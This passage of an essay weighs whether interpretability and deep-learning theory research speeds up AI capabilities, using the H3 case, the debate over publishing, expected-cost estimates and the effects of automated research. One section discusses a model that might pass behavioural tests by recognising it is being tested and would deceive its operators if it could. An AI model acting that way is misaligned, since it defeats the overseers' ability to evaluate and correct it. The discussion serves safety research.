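The largest H3 model had only 2.7 billion parameters. That hybrid averaged 56.8 on SuperGLUE without examples in the prompt, compared with 55.5 for Meta's OPT and 54.6 for GPT-Neo, and a smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer. The H3 paper also produced software for running these layers efficiently, to which interpretability contributed nothing. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits the paper with this software and calls it a direct ancestor of the software behind later designs.

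The idea of mixing neighbouring tokens spread further. Mamba turned H3's shift into a short convolution, a weighted sum of the last few tokens. *Mamba-3 Part 1* describes this convolution as a core component of most strong linear models, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. One of the newest linear models is Kimi Delta Attention, which extends Gated DeltaNet. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) claim that a hybrid built on it outperforms full attention in fair comparisons. hfviewer, a site that analyses published models, lists short convolutions among its parts.

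This layer is now used in very large models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announces a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on it, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts 69 layers of this type among the model's 93. The later K3.1 Pro keeps all 69. The size of the benefit is unknown. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot's estimate of a 2.5-fold improvement in training efficiency covers the new attention, a sparser mixture-of-experts design and better data, so the short convolution can account for only part of it, possibly a very small part.

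Mamba-3 removes the convolution, and putting it back made performance slightly worse, though without it small models had more trouble learning artificial recall tasks. This is also evidence that the convolution is dispensable, but Mamba-3 changes the memory rule so that it blends neighbouring tokens by itself. Because the model still does the mixing in another way, the result supports the value of the idea more than it counts against it.

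Magdalena Wache brought the case to safety researchers' attention in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023). She thought H3 and Hyena, a successor that also credited interpretability work, would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, but she took them as proof that the danger was real. Chan replied on the same page that, as far as he knew, no capabilities advance credited to interpretability had survived scaling. That is harder to maintain now that Kimi K3, a model with trillions of parameters, uses a probable descendant of the smeared keys. It still seems likely that engineers would have had the short convolution within a year without Anthropic's paper, because at least two other groups had something similar. H3 therefore passes the first three steps through its descendants but probably fails the fourth.

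H3 is only the case that people noticed, so it may be a poor guide to the whole field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that a broad effort to analyse attention has produced many fundamental improvements, and gives attention sinks as an example. The weights in an attention head must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to often puts most of its weight on the first token. OpenAI's open models of 2025 give each head a learned extra term in the sum, which lets it attend to nothing. Much of this analysis was informal and unrelated to safety, but it shows that people who look inside models find things to fix.

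### Should researchers publish?

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their 2023 essay on publishing interpretability research partly because of the concern over H3. They say such research can help capabilities by improving models directly, inspiring someone else's design, or providing tools that let developers iterate faster. They knew of two cases of inspiration and none of direct improvement. They consider it safe to publish work that detects a property of a model or finds another circuit like those already known, but advise sharing a foundational insight first with a small number of trusted people. Their main argument for openness is that the problem is large and needs many people who can build on and criticize each other's results.

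They also argued that interpretability's record may be a poor guide to its future. It may have done little for capabilities only because it is not yet good at anything, and once it becomes useful for safety, it may become just as useful for capabilities. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based his warning on this possibility. He supports interpretability research and thinks the field should grow, but he expects that if it ever succeeds well enough to matter, researchers will find serious capabilities improvements before they make AI safe, and will need to be working in private by then. He proposed a network across organizations whose members would share results freely and promise not to use them to advance the frontier. He added that openly published capabilities research is a much larger problem.

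Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who contributed an opinion to Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish. He also thought secrecy would stunt a young field, and that newcomers worry far too much about their first project, which will almost certainly have no effect, good or bad. Stephen Casper, another contributor, argued that when work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

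Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, defended that research in a 2023 essay against the charge that it had sped up AI. He argued that the method mattered little to commercial progress at first, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway by the time it mattered. He also thought holding it back would have created an overhang, in which people underestimate AI for a while and then catch up abruptly. The estimates of lead time support part of his argument, since a direct lead ends once others would have found the method. His argument is weaker when an early product attracts continuing investment, as ChatGPT did.

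When Timaeus announced its founding in October 2023, it acknowledged that progress in singular learning theory or in its study of training phases could speed up capabilities in the medium term. It said it was asking other researchers for advice and would set up arrangements to manage the risk. Outsiders would find it hard to check how often the group has held something back.

Withholding a result delays its use only until someone else finds it. Secrecy is therefore most useful for ideas like Muon's, which nobody found by trial and error for nine years, and of little use for a rule that engineers are about to fit from data. A publication policy also doesn't stop the people who see a result first from using it. Five of the researchers behind μP's best-known paper also worked on GPT-4. A safety team inside an AI company can keep a finding out of the journals while its colleagues use it in the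 next training run.

### What one project might cost

Suppose 99 of every 100 theory projects add nothing to capabilities, and the other one brings a 2-fold gain in training efficiency forward by a year. At the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, a 2-fold gain equals 93 days of progress. Each project therefore advances capabilities by an expected 0.93 days, or about 22 hours, until the gain would have arrived anyway.

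The lead matters most if it is in effect when AI becomes dangerous. If that moment is equally likely to come at any point in the next ten years of progress, a one-year lead has about a 10 per cent chance of covering it, so the expected shift is 0.093 days, or 2.2 hours. The table repeats this calculation for a modest but more likely gain and for a very large but rare one.

| Chance of success | Gain | Brought forward by | Lead while it lasts | Expected shift per project |
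|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.3-fold | 6 months | 35 days | 2.1 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 2-fold | 1 year | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10-fold | 5 years | 310 days | 3.7 hours |

So a rare breakthrough can outweigh many small contributions. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly warn that five harmless publications do not show that a sixth, more important one will be harmless.

Whether 2.2 hours is a lot depends on what the project contributes. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, a project takes one of them a year, and the only harm in AI arriving early is that they have less time. Each day lost is then 1,000/365, or 2.7, researcher-years. A shift of 2.2 hours, or 0.093 days, loses 0.26 researcher-years. That is less than the one researcher-year an average project contributes, so the project is worth doing. But if AI is certain to become dangerous while the lead lasts, the shift is 0.93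 days and the loss is 2.6 researcher-years. The project then has to be more than twice as useful as average safety work to be worth doing. By this reckoning, caution should increase as dangerous capabilities come closer and as the safety field grows.

One in a hundred is probably too pessimistic as an average, because theorists have published thousands of papers on deep learning and only about ten cases in this history have a serious claim to have changed how developers build large models. The chance could easily be higher for a project on learning rates for very wide networks, and should be far lower for one on the learning coefficient of small models. The calculation also treats usefulness for safety and for capabilities as unrelated. If Soares is right, the one project in a hundred that advances capabilities is also the one most likely to help with safety, a trade-off that the average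 doesn't show.

### If theory rarely helps capabilities, why expect it to help safety?

Theory looks harmless because it seems to have had little effect, which also makes it look useless. A commenter on Wache's post notes that interpretability has almost never improved capabilities, as people like to point out, but says it has led to just as few improvements in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Anyone who expects theory to transform safety while leaving capabilities alone needs to explain why it would affect one and not the other.

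The best explanation is that trial and error easily produces faster progress but not understanding. An engineer who wants a lower loss can measure the loss without a theory, but there is no comparable measure of whether a model would deceive its operators if it had a real chance of succeeding. The model may behave well in every test because it is honest or because it recognizes that it is being tested. More behavioral tests of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, but an account of what the network computes would help.

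Another commenter on the same page suggests that capabilities may be easier to improve because there are many ways to improve them, in which case one more way adds little. A theoretical result about safety is harder to replace, and the first workable solution to a safety problem could be worth a great deal.

This reply removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't show that theory will succeed. Theory is valuable for safety because safety can't be measured quickly, but this also makes errors in the theory harder to notice. The original explanation of batch normalization survived for three years although anyone could have tested it, and a mistaken account of deception might survive longer. There is little positive evidence. Safety researchers point to techniques that steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its internal signals, one of which grew out of interpretability research on a network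 that played the board game Othello, but these techniques came more from experiments on trained models than from derivations.

Safety may also require much more understanding than capabilities do. Lucius Bushnaq, another contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, thinks that reliably detecting deception may require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. If he is right, partial understanding brings small gains in capabilities but nothing decisive for safety, and full understanding brings large gains in both. For example, a rule that saves 10 per cent of a developer's compute is useful at once, but an explanation that covers 10 per cent of what a model does could miss dangerous behaviour in the rest.

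Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing narrower questions. A commenter on Wache's post recommends studying how models represent values, because any applications would probably concern alignment. The commenter expects a general solution to superposition to do more harm than good unless advanced AI is close. A reply argues that broad research may uncover problems nobody knew to look for. Both points are reasonable, but the record favours the narrower approach in one respect, because the theories that sped up training were about training.

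### Will the past hold?

Theory mattered little in the past because people could run experiments faster than they could prove theorems. AI systems can now do some of each. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

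Easier derivations should increase the amount of theory, but perhaps not the amount that helps developers, because proofs were seldom the obstacle. Theorists proved a great deal about the neural tangent kernel, but it described the wrong kind of training. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that a real network satisfies them. AI may have a larger effect on results that already exist. Spectral descent went unused from 2015 until 2024. An AI system that can read the whole literature, write efficient code for an old idea and test it overnight could shorten such gaps, which would raise the risk from theory papers already in print.

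Automation also makes each theorist easier to replace. If a company's systems would derive the next result like μP within weeks, a safety researcher who publishes it first makes it available only weeks earlier. Each project therefore carries less risk, even if theory as a whole contributes more to capabilities.

Automated experiments, by contrast, lower theory's value, because agents that can run thousands of small trials without supervision strengthen experimentation, which has always beaten theory. But in an economic model that Tadepalli attributes to Cunningham and Shetty, research is like picking apples, and AI can reach only those below a certain height. If automated trials use up the improvements within reach, the remaining ones will be those that small experiments miss, and a derivation that predicts behaviour at large scale would then be worth more.

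Whether this happens depends on compute, because automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas. A proof takes far less compute than a large training run, so a shortage of compute would make theory more attractive relative to experiments. It would also make each gain last longer. If training compute grew twofold a year instead of fivefold, and algorithms still improved threefold, a doubling of efficiency would be worth 141 days of progress instead of 93. If automation instead raised algorithmic progress to tenfold a year while compute kept growing fivefold, it would be worth 65 days.

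Tadepalli gives a reason to take efficiency gains more seriously than these figures suggest. He models whether AI progress could become self-sustaining with a fixed stock of chips and researchers, which requires two returns to exceed 1. The first is how many times the efficiency of automated research doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The second is the same measure for the limit that human-only tasks place on research. He estimates the first at 1.07 and the second at 3.45, with wide uncertainty about both. Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49 per cent of his simulations, and the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of all simulations. Progress never becomes self-sustaining in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it does in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

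Theory that steadily reduced the compute AI systems need to run could therefore matter more near that threshold than a lead of a few weeks implies. A single gain would not be enough, because the condition is about how fast efficiency keeps improving. Cunningham and colleagues, whose 2026 paper Tadepalli discusses, also separate what AI systems can do from how efficiently they do it. But they measure the overall responses directly instead of deriving them from a model of tasks. Tadepalli's calculation leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Including it would make a self-sustaining acceleration less likely, but would also raise the value of any theory that makes an experiment unnecessary.

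Secrecy at AI companies makes publishing theory less risky than it appears, but it also makes harm harder to detect. Companies read public theory and publish little in return, so safety researchers outside them often can't tell whether a result is new, and may withhold something that every large developer already knows. But when a company does adopt an outside result, nobody outside may find out, so the lack of visible harm is weaker evidence that publishing is safe. A commenter on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* thinks interpretability has made no major difference to capabilities so far. The commenter adds that before an approach has produced strong results, a laboratory's decision to invest in it often depends on what appeals to its leaders and which researchers happen to be free. An outside theorist could therefore influence such a decision without ever learning of it.
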